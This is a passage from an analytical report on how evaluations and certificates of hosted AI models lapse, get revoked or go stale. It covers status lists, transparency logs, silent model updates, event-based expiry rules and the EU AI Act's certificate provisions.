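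Many credentials share a list, so an issuer that sees someone download it can't tell which credential they are checking. Looker and colleagues call this herd privacy, and it is weaker for an issuer with few credentials. Even if an evaluator with 20 approvals used a list with 131,072 positions, it would know that every download concerned one of the 20, and the customer's internet address might narrow them down. A dishonest issuer could also give each credential its own list. Both standards suggest letting another organisation host the list, so that the issuer doesn't see who downloads it.

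Longley and colleagues also let a different organisation sign the list. They mention legal, institutional and political reasons for separating the authority to issue a credential from the authority to revoke it. In the September case, the evaluator could sign the approval and a regulator could control its status.

The standard also covers more than revocation. A "suspension" bit can be reversed. A "refresh" bit signals to relying parties that an updated credential is available, but the old one stays valid. If the evaluator repeated its September test on snapshot A with more questions, it could set the refresh bit for the first record. The bit would be less suitable for announcing snapshot B, because a test of B is not an updated test of A.

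The status applies to the credential, not necessarily to the fact behind it. A university might revoke a digital degree certificate because someone had compromised the university's signing system, but the graduate would still have the degree. An evaluator might likewise have to revoke an accurate record.

### How long an old list can circulate

A status list is signed in advance and covers many credentials, so an old copy can be replayed. Both standards let the issuer include an expiry time and a "time to live", which give very different protection.

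Nobody should rely on a list after its expiry time. The time to live is how long a client should keep its copy before looking for a new one. Under the caching rule that Looker and colleagues recommend, this period starts when the client fetches the list. When it ends, an honest server sends the latest version. But someone who controls the connection can send the same old list every time, and the client will accept it and restart the period. Only the expiry time, or the client's own limit on the signature's age, stops this.

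The sample list in Looker and colleagues' draft has a time to live of 12 hours but expires 7,000 days after signing, or about 19 years. These values illustrate the format and are not recommendations. If an issuer copied them, the system would work well in normal use, but someone could replay an old list until it expired. Looker and colleagues recommend that issuers include both times but require neither. Longley and colleagues suggest no minimum or maximum validity period because needs differ so much.

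Suppose the evaluator signs a status list at 06:00 every day. Each list is valid for 48 hours and has a time to live of 12 hours. At 09:00 on 10 September, the evaluator withdraws the approval and immediately publishes a new list. A customer who fetched the old list at 08:59 will fetch the list again at 20:59 and learn of the withdrawal about 12 hours late. If the company controls the connection and keeps returning the old list, the customer will accept it until 06:00 on 12 September, 45 hours after the withdrawal.

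The company could also send the list with the approval, much as a web server staples an OCSP response. Longley and colleagues allow this because the issuer then doesn't learn who is checking, but they point out that the relying party may want to fetch a more recent list itself.

If the relying party can't get a valid list, Looker and colleagues say that it *should* reject the credential, which leaves some room for soft fail. They say it *must* reject a credential whose position lies beyond the end of the list. The review history of the IETF's *Token Status List (TSL)* (2026) shows that an earlier draft used "should" for this second case too. Orie Steele, a reviewer who had also co-written the W3C standard, asked what it would mean to accept a credential when the list provides no information about its status.

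A court might need an old list to determine in December whether the approval was in force on 5 September. Both standards let an issuer offer past versions. Looker and colleagues require the client to check that the requested time falls between the list's signing and its expiry, because a simple file server may ignore the date and return the current list. They advise most issuers not to offer past versions, since these let others trace the history of a person's credentials. That objection seems weaker when the credential is a company's permission to sell a model.

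### What a log entry proves

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't remove them unnoticed. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2025), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set out a general design for such logs, known as SCITT, which the IETF published as RFC 9943 in 2026. An issuer submits a signed statement, and the log's operator checks that it meets the log's rules, records it and returns a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues compare this to having a document notarised.

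One of the problems they start from is the one in the September case. They also mention the reverse, where a signature expires while the signed item is still good.

The receipt contains a mathematical proof that the statement is in the log. Many logs use a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes every entry, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value, the root, is left. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄,

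root = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

The operator signs the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, it supplies h₄ and H(h₁ ‖ h₂). Anyone who has the entry can then calculate the root and compare it with the signed one. The proof stays short as the log grows, with only about 20 hashes needed for a log of a million entries.

Suppose the evaluator registers its approval of snapshot A as entry 3, then withdraws that approval on 10 September in entry 5. The receipt for entry 3 still verifies on 12 September, because adding entry 5 doesn't change the old root or the operator's signature on it. The receipt proves that the evaluator registered the approval, but it can't show whether a later entry cancelled it.

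The customer would have to search every entry after the approval to find the withdrawal, or rely on someone else to do so. The customer would also need to know that the search had reached the end of the log. The company could present a signed root from 9 September, which is as genuine as one from 12 September, and the log would appear to end before the withdrawal. The log therefore needs its own nonce or validity window. This also applies to proposals to publish revocations of AI certificates in a log.

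Birkholz and colleagues want users to be able to confirm that they have a complete history of the statements about a product, but they leave open how the parties "discover and notify each other of changes". The strength of their design is accountability. Once the evaluator had registered the withdrawal, it couldn't later deny it, and the company would struggle to argue that nobody could have known.

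### Signed models

Developers can already sign the model itself. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025. The software hashes each of the model's files and signs the list of hashes. The signed list doesn't include an expiry date for the model or an address for checking its status.

Many signers use Sigstore, which issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes and records the signature in a public log. The recorded time shows that the developer signed while the certificate was valid, so users can keep accepting the signature for years after the certificate expires. This helps someone check an old model, but it doesn't show whether the developer still recommends the model or an evaluator still approves of it. Sigstore does use TUF's short-lived timestamp files, but to keep its own keys current.

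In the September case, such a signature would help the customer confirm that a downloaded copy was the snapshot named in the approval. The customer would still need a current status statement from the evaluator to learn about the withdrawal.

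## When does an evaluation stop describing the model in use?

An evaluator can withdraw an approval only after learning that something has changed. The age of the evaluation is a poor guide to whether it has, because some hosted models behave the same way for months while others change within days of a test.

### Months without a change, or one new instruction

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues measured how often hosted models change. They sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (each the address at which a provider serves one model), for about 12 weeks per endpoint on average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints and none on the other 160, which included all 19 of OpenAI's.

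Endpoints changed 0.86 times a year on average, but those at Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, changed 2.2 times. A single validity period for all providers would therefore be too long for some models and needlessly short for others. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, so publishing a model's weights doesn't ensure that a host will keep serving it the same way.

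A change outside the weights can take effect at once. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes such a change to Claude Code, the company's programming tool. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the tool's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's request. The line limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Anthropic had found no harm in several weeks of internal tests, but in a broader set it later found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the line on 20 April.

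The change did not affect customers who used the models through the API. An evaluation of Opus 4.6 through the API would have stayed accurate for them, but for four days it would have slightly overstated how well the model performed in Claude Code. The same kind of edit can do more damage. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

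An AI agent, which carries out tasks with software tools, may change even without an update. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that an agent can accumulate misleading memories and that a tool it relies on can change. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that evidence about a stable classifier might last for years and evidence about an agent in a shifting market for weeks.

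### What a model's name refers to

A certificate has to name the model it describes, but similar names can differ in whether they always refer to the same model. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6 names one fixed snapshot. Google offers a "latest" name that it moves to each new release after giving two weeks' notice by email, and says its stable models "usually don't change".

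Even a fixed model ID may identify only part of the system. Anthropic keeps the weights constant for each model ID but may change the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers and the software that chooses each word. It says these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour.

In *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall examined whether an outsider can connect a published evaluation to the model a provider serves. They scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

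The scorecard for the nine providers has 29 questions and a maximum of 37 points. It covers version names, change logs, chatbots, retirement policies, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. The mean score was 16.4, or 44%, and the range was from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Some of the results were:

| Practice | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Put a version or date in model names | 9 |
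| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Document a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Publish a full mapping from product names to snapshots | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot in a safety evaluation | 1, in part |
| Let an outsider trace a response to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |
| Tie the usage policy to a model version | 0 |

Model providers publish evaluations, but outsiders can't confirm which served model the evaluations describe. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. OpenAI's API offers a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but OpenAI doesn't say in the report whether that is the version it tested.

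Anthropic came closest, stating in its Claude Opus 4.7 report that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Some of the figures for dangerous capabilities, however, are the highest from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Customers still have to take Anthropic's word that the API is serving the snapshot named in the report. Hardware attestation could provide independent evidence, but Abraham and Bucknall found no public mechanism of any kind for this at the nine providers.

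Eight providers keep a change log, but most entries concern new models and prices. Three or four providers (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven providers that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

The same GPT-5 model can also behave differently on Azure than on OpenAI's own API, because Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's API doesn't. Together AI is the only host that discloses the numerical precision at which it stores each model's weights. Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash and keeps old versions available, which shows that a host can offer stable references.

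One author scored every provider from public documents and ordinary API access. The other audited the evidence for each score but didn't rescore the providers, so the study doesn't show how closely two raters would agree. A difference of a point or two between companies therefore means little. The zeros are more reliable, because the authors searched specifically for counterexamples. But the study covers only public disclosure at one time, and a provider with a low score may have kept careful internal records. Meta's API was also open only to some users for part of the study.

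### Eleven versions of deepseek-chat

Abraham and Bucknall's main example of a product name whose underlying model changes is deepseek-chat. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten versions under that name between May 2024 and December 2025. An eleventh followed in April 2026, when DeepSeek pointed the name at V4 Flash and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. The shortest interval between versions was seven days, in September 2025, and the longest was five months.

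When DeepSeek upgraded the model behind "deepseek-chat" on 24 March 2025, the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 39.6 to 59.4. A certificate that gave the earlier score for "deepseek-chat" would no longer have described the service well from that day.

The newer, more precise-looking names have also been reassigned to different models. In April 2026, deepseek-v4-flash referred to a preview. On 31 July, DeepSeek replaced the preview with the official release, which had the same architecture and size but new final-stage training. On 10 September, it retired that model too and redirected the name to V4.1 Flash. Tencent Cloud, which hosts DeepSeek's models, postponed the July upgrade, so for a time the name referred to the preview at Tencent and the official release at DeepSeek.

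DeepSeek reported that the July version of V4 Flash scored 76.7 on CyberGym, which tests how well models reproduce software vulnerabilities. V4.1 Flash scored 88.1 in September. The test set-ups may have differed, but an approval that depended on a score below 80 would have needed review after 41 days. An approval of deepseek-v4-flash from 1 September to 31 December would have matched the model behind that name for nine days. DeepSeek introduced the name deepseek-flash on 10 September and switched it to a newer model 37 days later.

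A fixed snapshot usually lasts longer. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists a Claude Sonnet 4.5 snapshot dated 29 September 2025 for retirement on 30 November 2026, 14 months later. Customers received two months' notice. Other services may drop a model sooner. GitHub (2026) planned to remove Sonnet 4.5 from its Copilot programming assistant on 1 September.

### Who would notice?

Revocation begins with someone noticing a change and deciding that it matters. The total delay is

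time relying on an outdated approval = time to notice + time to decide + exposure time

Suppose an evaluator takes ten days to discover a change and one more to withdraw its approval, and each of its status answers is valid for 48 hours. A customer could rely on the approval for up to 13 days after the change. With eight-hour answers, the maximum would fall only to 11 days and eight hours. Ten days is plausible. Even with full access to the code, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of another fault in Claude Code, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning.

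A live status check can't shorten the time to notice, and it doesn't help if the answer is about the wrong model. If the approval in the September case had named the company's product instead of snapshot A, a fresh "good" response would also have seemed to cover snapshot B, which nobody had tested.

Outsiders can detect some changes cheaply. Chauvin and colleagues used log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives to possible next words or word fragments. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over many requests. If aᵢ is the average for word i in one period, bᵢ is the average in the next, and n is the number of different words observed, the change score is

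S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

For their hourly monitoring, the researchers compared each set of 24 responses with the next 24. They flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This strict rule limits false alarms but can miss small changes.

They also tested the method on 290 deliberately altered versions of five small models. It gave a randomly chosen altered model a higher change score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% when the test was 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, checking hourly for a year would cost 14 cents with the one-letter prompt and $332 with the algebra questions.

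On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach supplied log probabilities. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and answer it from an old version. And an alarm doesn't show whether the provider has replaced the model or only its graphics processors. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

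Contracts may discourage closer checks. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either ban benchmarking or restrict competitive use broadly enough to cover it. They propose legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. Without that protection, the company that changed a model is often the one best placed to notice the change.

### Expiry by event

An expiry date can't anticipate a new system prompt, so several authors propose that certain events should also end or suspend an evaluation's use. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three kinds of trigger:

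- **A capability trigger** requires a full new evaluation if a change moves benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or gives it a new dangerous ability.
- **A drift trigger** requires updated documentation if responses to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold.
- **A component trigger** requires disclosure within a fixed time if the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, safety classifier, router or tools.

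A component trigger would have applied to the Claude Code edit on the day Anthropic made it. A capability trigger could have missed the edit, since the first tests found nothing. But disclosure alone wouldn't have shown whether earlier evaluations still applied. Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds to later work, and warn that providers could optimise for the chosen tests while the model drifted in other ways.

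In R-BED, a November 2026 method for making deployment decisions, Srivastava proposes an Evidence Validity Register. Each entry records a claim, the test that supports it and the exact configuration tested. It also has a date by which someone must review the evidence and, optionally, a later expiry date. An approval can't outlast the expiry date of any evidence it depends on.

The entry also states whether the evidence depends on each component critically, to a relevant degree or only peripherally. When a component changes, the default effect depends on this label and the size of the change:

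| Size of change | If the dependency is critical | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Review | No effect | No effect |
| Minor change | Retest | Review | No effect |
| Major change | Invalid | Retest | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means nobody may use the evidence for a new decision until someone reruns the test, though the evidence can support an existing approval until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

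Srivastava illustrates the register with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds. In the example, none of 60 forced attempts to exceed the refund limit succeeds, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6% on the limit's failure rate. This evidence depends critically on the model, so a major model change invalidates it, and whoever authorised the agent must review that decision. The evidence also depends to a relevant degree on the system prompt, but a small edit to the prompt does not affect its validity.

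The graded effects would spare evaluators from repeating every test after every edit, which seems necessary if providers make changes regularly. But the outcome depends on how people label the changes. The Claude Code edit was one line long and had passed weeks of tests, so an engineer could reasonably have called it a patch. If the evidence's dependency on the prompt was labelled "relevant", the register would not have triggered any action. The register also doesn't model the combined effect of many patches. If a provider doesn't disclose a change, the evaluator can't enter it, and only the review and expiry dates offer protection.

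Srivastava acknowledges that there is no evidence yet that the register works in practice, and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. The published software package doesn't include the register. A separate script reproduces the refund example, but Srivastava chose the dependency labels to match results already printed in the specification. The match therefore confirms that the rules are consistent but doesn't show that they would catch a real problem.

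### The aviation comparison

Aviation has used event-based expiry for years. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes DO-330, a standard for qualifying the software tools that companies use when certifying aircraft software. It distinguishes three situations:

1. If the tool, its requirements, its operating environment and its records are all unchanged, its qualification still applies.
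2. If only the operating environment has changed, the applicant must demonstrate that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
3. If the tool has changed, the applicant must requalify it. An analysis of the change determines which earlier evidence remains valid.

Old evidence therefore applies only if the applicant proves that it still does. A change counts if it affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objectives, however small it looks. This is stricter than the default table in R-BED, where the size of a change can decide its effect. Under the aviation rule, whoever made the Claude Code edit couldn't have dismissed it just for being one line long.

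Zietsman adds that evidence can become invalid when an assumption fails, even if nobody has updated anything. In the example of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, engineers can verify that the neural network matches a table of correct actions, but the table assumes perfect sensors and other aircraft that cooperate. If either assumption fails, the assurance no longer holds, even though the network still matches the table.

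To see whether AI practice has anything similar, Zietsman examined 34 documents that govern AI systems, a category that includes system prompts and agent instruction files. Five AI models from two families rated the documents, and all five found that none stated when it should expire or need review. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme and acknowledges that using it to find a gap is circular. The circularity matters less for a plain question such as whether a document contains an expiry condition. But these documents aren't evaluation certificates, so the finding can't show how often certificates lack such conditions.

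The aviation rules show that an industry can operate event-based expiry. Zietsman credits them with making aviation software highly reliable but doesn't compare systems with and without them. The comparison with hosted AI is also weaker because an aviation applicant can see which version of a tool it is using. The rule that evidence lapses unless someone proves it still applies would transfer most easily to the AI provider, which knows what it has changed, whereas a customer could rarely supply that proof.

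### When the test itself gets old

An evaluation can lose its value even if the tested model and everything around it stay the same. Many evaluations use another AI model as a judge, and its provider may retire it. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* draws on a survey of 22 model retirements at three providers, in which the median time from release to retirement was 16.45 months and the shortest was under four months.

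A replacement model may make different decisions from its predecessor. Groq recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to customers who had been using Llama 3.3 70B. The two models disagreed on 19 of 50 cases that each required approval or refusal (38%, 95% interval 26% to 52%). Llama approved 23 cases and GPT-OSS approved six. Repeating the same question rarely changed a model's decision, so random variation is unlikely to explain the difference.

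This comparison came after the original experiment and used the responses already collected. GPT-OSS could write longer responses and had a reasoning setting that Llama lacked, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume that a recommended replacement will give the same verdicts. If an evaluator retested snapshot A with a new judge and the score fell, it couldn't tell whether the model or the judge had caused the drop. It could run the old judge again only if the provider still offered it. Providers can also restrict access to a model before retiring it. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had actively used them before, so a new evaluator might be unable to repeat a test on a model that other customers were still using.

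Tests can also become saturated, meaning that leading models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish them well. In July 2026, DeepSeek reported a score of 82.7 for V4 Flash on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. In September, V4.1 Flash scored 90.6 on that version but only 31.2 on version 4.0. By October, DeepSeek was reporting only version 4.0 results. A certificate that listed "Terminal-Bench: 90.6" without the version number would soon have misled readers.

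The original result is still true after a test becomes saturated, but it may no longer support the approval that relied on it. R-BED's list of components that can change includes prompts, tools and data but not the test or the judge, so it could miss this problem unless someone noticed it at the scheduled review. *Beyond Component Testing* counts benchmark ageing as a kind of change, and asks evaluators to state in advance which changes invalidate a claim and how much they must then retest.

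*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a public system that collects about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. An optional field records whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, has been deprecated or has a newer version. If the developer leaves it empty, readers see no status. Retesting may also be difficult, because the published record lacks at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result for 96.5% of the system's combinations of model, benchmark and measurement.

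## What do published AI certification schemes and laws provide?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 44 of the EU AI Act has limited how long official certificates for AI systems can last and set rules for when issuers withdraw them. Researchers and companies have also published technical designs for AI certificates, and some of these designs include a public record of withdrawals. Before relying on a certificate from any of these schemes, the customer in the September case would want to know how long it lasts, what can end it early, how customers find out, and whether an old copy could still pass.

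### Four or five years under EU law

The Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which fall into two groups. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices. Annex III covers sensitive uses, including hiring, education and biometric identification. For some of these systems, a notified body (a testing organisation approved by a national authority) must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The notified body issues the certificate.

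A certificate lasts for the period written on it, up to five years for an Annex I system and four for an Annex III system. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, can ask for extensions of up to the same length, but the notified body must reassess the system each time. A supplement to a certificate is valid only while the certificate is.

Four years is more than seven times the 200-day maximum now allowed for a web certificate. It is also a long time for a hosted model. For example, the name deepseek-chat referred to eleven versions in about two years.

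The power to end a certificate early therefore matters more than the expiry date. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider must have a way to appeal.

A certificate can remain in force after its issuer has found a fault. The EU AI Act requires only an "appropriate" deadline, while issuers of web certificates have between 24 hours and five days to revoke. A longer period is reasonable if the fault is small and a sudden withdrawal would take a medical device out of use, but during that period a buyer would see an unchanged certificate.

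A change to the system can also make a certificate out of date. Article 43 of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", so whether one is needed can depend on who decides that a change is substantial. R-BED's labels for patches and major changes similarly depend on who assigns them.

Suppose a notified body certifies a face-recognition system on 3 January 2028 for the full four years and withdraws the certificate a year later. The certificate still shows an expiry date in January 2032. A buyer who checks only the certificate could accept it for three years after the withdrawal, compared with 112 days in the September case.

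### Which systems need a certificate, and when

The Act would not have required a certificate for the customer-support model in the September case. According to the official text of the Digital Omnibus on EUR-Lex, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that notified bodies assess. Providers of other Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, assess their own compliance.

The Digital Omnibus is a 2026 law that amended the AI Act and postponed many of its obligations. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives late technical standards as the main reason. Without them, companies would have had to demonstrate compliance before anyone had settled how to measure it. Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out the amended timetable, from which these dates come:

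| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Approval and supervision of notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Certificates, reports of withdrawals, and registration |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex I |

The rules for certificates are already in force, but companies don't yet have to meet the requirements that a certificate is supposed to confirm, because the Omnibus postponed those requirements without amending the articles on certificates. Notified bodies that already assess Annex I products under other laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the AI Act.

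The Omnibus also exempted AI in machinery from most of the Act's direct requirements, including the limit on certificates. The European Commission must instead add equivalent safety requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028.

Some high-risk systems may never need a certificate. If a provider lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without one, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private buyer in 2031 could therefore be offered a face-recognition system that lawfully has no certificate. The missing certificate alone wouldn't show that something was wrong, just as a missing stapled answer doesn't on the web.

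### Who hears about a withdrawal

Article 45 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to report every suspended, restricted or withdrawn certificate to the national authority that supervises it and to the other notified bodies. Sharing reports among notified bodies makes it harder for a provider to take a rejected system to a second assessor without mentioning the first. The article sets no deadline for these reports and doesn't require the notified body to tell customers or the public.

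The EU AI Act does set a deadline when a notified body loses its own approval, which is roughly like a certificate authority losing its right to issue certificates. The body has ten days to inform the providers concerned. Here too, the duty is to tell the companies that hold certificates, not the customers who rely on them.

A customer could look in the EU's database of high-risk systems. The European Commission lists the information providers must supply, including the certificate's type, number and expiry date, the name or number of the notified body, and a scanned copy of the certificate. Providers must also state whether the system is on the market or in service, no longer is, or has been recalled.

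That status describes the AI system, and the list has no separate item for the certificate's status. If a provider stopped selling a system after losing its certificate, the database should show that the system was no longer on the market, but not why. The entry might not change at all if the certificate was suspended, or if it was restricted in a way that let the provider keep selling the system for fewer uses. The scanned copy would still show the original expiry date. Software also can't verify a digital signature from a scan, so the database is of little use for an automatic check.

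It does give a buyer the certificate number and the name of the notified body. A buyer who contacted that body before signing a contract could learn of a withdrawal that the provider hadn't mentioned. But the EU AI Act doesn't oblige the notified body to answer, and requires it to protect confidential information it has obtained.

Customers may also learn of problems with some systems from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the Act. The Omnibus put it in charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission is responsible for any outside assessment these systems need, but delegates the work to a notified body.

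The AI Office must publish its decisions that a company has broken the rules, including the company's name and any penalty. Before deciding, it must send the company its preliminary findings. A notified body could withdraw a certificate long before this process ended, or without the AI Office opening a case. The published decisions are therefore useful evidence about a company but can't replace a list of withdrawn certificates.

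### A licence that insurers could cancel

In *AI Deployment Authorisation*, Saparning proposes to give customers better access to this information. A hospital's software could query the certificate before using an AI system, and a public log would record every revocation.

The decision to issue a certificate would depend on five scores, each from 0 to 100. They cover risk (R), alignment with intended goals (A), effects on third parties (E), human control (C) and auditability (T). A regulator sets a threshold τ for each jurisdiction and field of use, and the usual rule approves a system only if

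min(R, A, E, C, T) ≥ τ

A high score in one area can't make up for a low score in another. If safety is critical, the lower end of each score's confidence interval must also exceed the threshold. For example, a control score of 82 with an interval from 74 to 90 would fail a threshold of 80.

The published rule appears to contain a mistake. Saparning defines R as the probability and severity of harm, and E as the magnitude of effects such as discrimination. Under a literal reading, a more dangerous system would get higher scores and pass more easily. Higher scores are probably meant to indicate safer systems, since the paper also treats a falling risk score as a reason to suspend a certificate. A regulator would have to settle this before expecting two evaluators to reach the same decision.

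Each certificate has an expiry date, but the proposal doesn't specify how long a certificate should last, so one valid for a day and one valid for ten years would both fit the format. A regulator could approve a system on condition that someone reassesses it more often than usual.

Certificates could also end early in more ways than under EU law. Saparning proposes that authorisation lapse automatically if an update or new data pushes a score below its threshold. Insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators could each cancel it too. Cancellation would then depend less on a single issuer noticing a problem, but a relying party would need to see the decisions of all three. The proposal's shared log is meant to give everyone the same information, but the proposal sets no maximum age for an answer from the log, so someone could show a customer an old version that ends before the cancellation.

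The proposal's use of insurance may be its most practical part. An insurer could require an active certificate for cover, which would give the operator of an AI system a strong reason to check for revocation. If the insurer also checked the log, the operator would gain nothing by keeping an old copy of the certificate. Insurance would help less with operators willing to run their systems uninsured.

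Saparning describes no working implementation. Under the plan, insurers would adopt the certificates in 2026–2027, regulators would write the thresholds into their rules in 2027–2029, and international bodies would follow from 2029.

### A check at the gate

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an earlier check, before an organisation lets a model into its own systems. Companies often build AI products from model files, datasets and software packages that others have published. The proposed "promotion gate" examines each of these before anyone uses it for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

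The supplier provides two kinds of signed claims. Training claims describe how the model was produced, including the versions of the data and code. Release claims describe the finished file, including its format, the results of malware scans, a summary of any evaluations and the permissions it needs. Each claim contains a hash of the file it describes, so evidence about one snapshot can't pass as evidence about another, even if both files have the same name.

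The gate then allows the file, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine. Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads a model with no signing identity, in a format that can run hidden code when opened. The gate scans the file without loading it, quarantines it and records what is missing. If the organisation also has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious files, it could open the model there. If the file unexpectedly attempted to contact the internet, the decision could change from quarantine to block.

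Quarantine is a useful middle option between soft fail and hard fail, but the design uses it for missing or insufficient evidence about a file. Tan and colleagues don't discuss how long a claim should last or how a supplier could withdraw one. A claim about a malware scan does include the scanner's version, so an organisation could write a policy that rejects results from an outdated scanner, though the paper doesn't propose one.

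If the customer in the September case had downloaded snapshot A and passed it through the gate on 9 September, the evaluator's withdrawal the next day would not have affected the model already in use. If the file had reached the gate on 12 September instead, the old evaluation summary would still have had a valid signature and the right hash. The gate also needs a file to examine, so it can't check a model that the customer uses only through an API.

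The paper states a position and does not yet report tests. Tan and colleagues intend to try the gate on a collection of malicious models, models with hidden backdoors, and a known attack that used a fake software package. They also plan to measure how much the gate slows work and how often it quarantines harmless files.

### Two Internet-Drafts

Two other designs are Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the IETF. An individual can submit one without the IETF's endorsement, and it expires after six months unless the author updates it. Neither design has standing as a standard, although one is presented as a standard and the other as intended for the IETF's standards track. Both drafts carry a notice that it is inappropriate to cite them except as work in progress.

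#### A record of how a company governs its AI

*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) specifies a signed record of how well an organisation manages its use of AI. The record covers eight areas, such as the organisation's list of AI systems, its control over who can use them and its response to incidents. It doesn't address whether any of the systems is safe or accurate.

An independent assessor, called an issuing partner, gives each area one of three levels. "Documented" requires at least three months of evidence that policies exist, "Operational" requires six months of evidence that people follow them, and "Adversarial-ready" requires a year of evidence that they withstand attacks. The overall level is normally the lowest level among the eight areas.

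The assessor then puts a hash of the record on a permanent public ledger. Hillier's draft requires the same claims and evidence to produce the same record every time, but it leaves out the scoring method, so another assessor couldn't reproduce a result from the draft alone.

The record states the period it covers, so a reader can at least see when the evidence ended. If a record covers 1 March to 31 August, a customer reading it in December can see that it doesn't cover the autumn. The record doesn't need an expiry date. The introduction describes a monthly record, but the requirements don't set how often records must be issued.

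Under the draft, an organisation that switches to a materially different version of a model must make a new entry on the ledger. When it reaches a higher level in any area, it gets a new record, and the old one remains available but is marked as superseded. Records from a model's working life stay valid after its developer retires the model, a rule that would suit an evaluation statement.

The revocation rule is less strict than under EU law. An issuing partner may revoke a record if it discovers false evidence or an undisclosed incident, but doesn't have to. A revocation adds the new status and the category of reason to the public ledger without deleting the original record.

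A relying party could learn of a revocation from a public registry, which the draft calls the authoritative record. But Hillier gives no address for the registry and doesn't say how soon revocations must appear there. The only status in the signed record is the one it had when it was issued, so someone who verified an old copy against its original ledger entry, without looking for later entries, would find nothing wrong.

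#### From training data to a single answer

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of signed statements covering a model's training data, its weights, any compressed version, its deployment and each answer it gives. Each statement includes a hash of the previous one, so an auditor could trace an answer back to the training data. The draft expired on 2 October 2026.

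Each statement about a single answer includes a timestamp and a nonce, and the recommended check rejects any answer more than 300 seconds old. In OCSP the client supplies the nonce, but here the AI provider's server generates it, and the draft describes no step in which the client supplies a value. The client can only check that it hasn't seen the nonce before.

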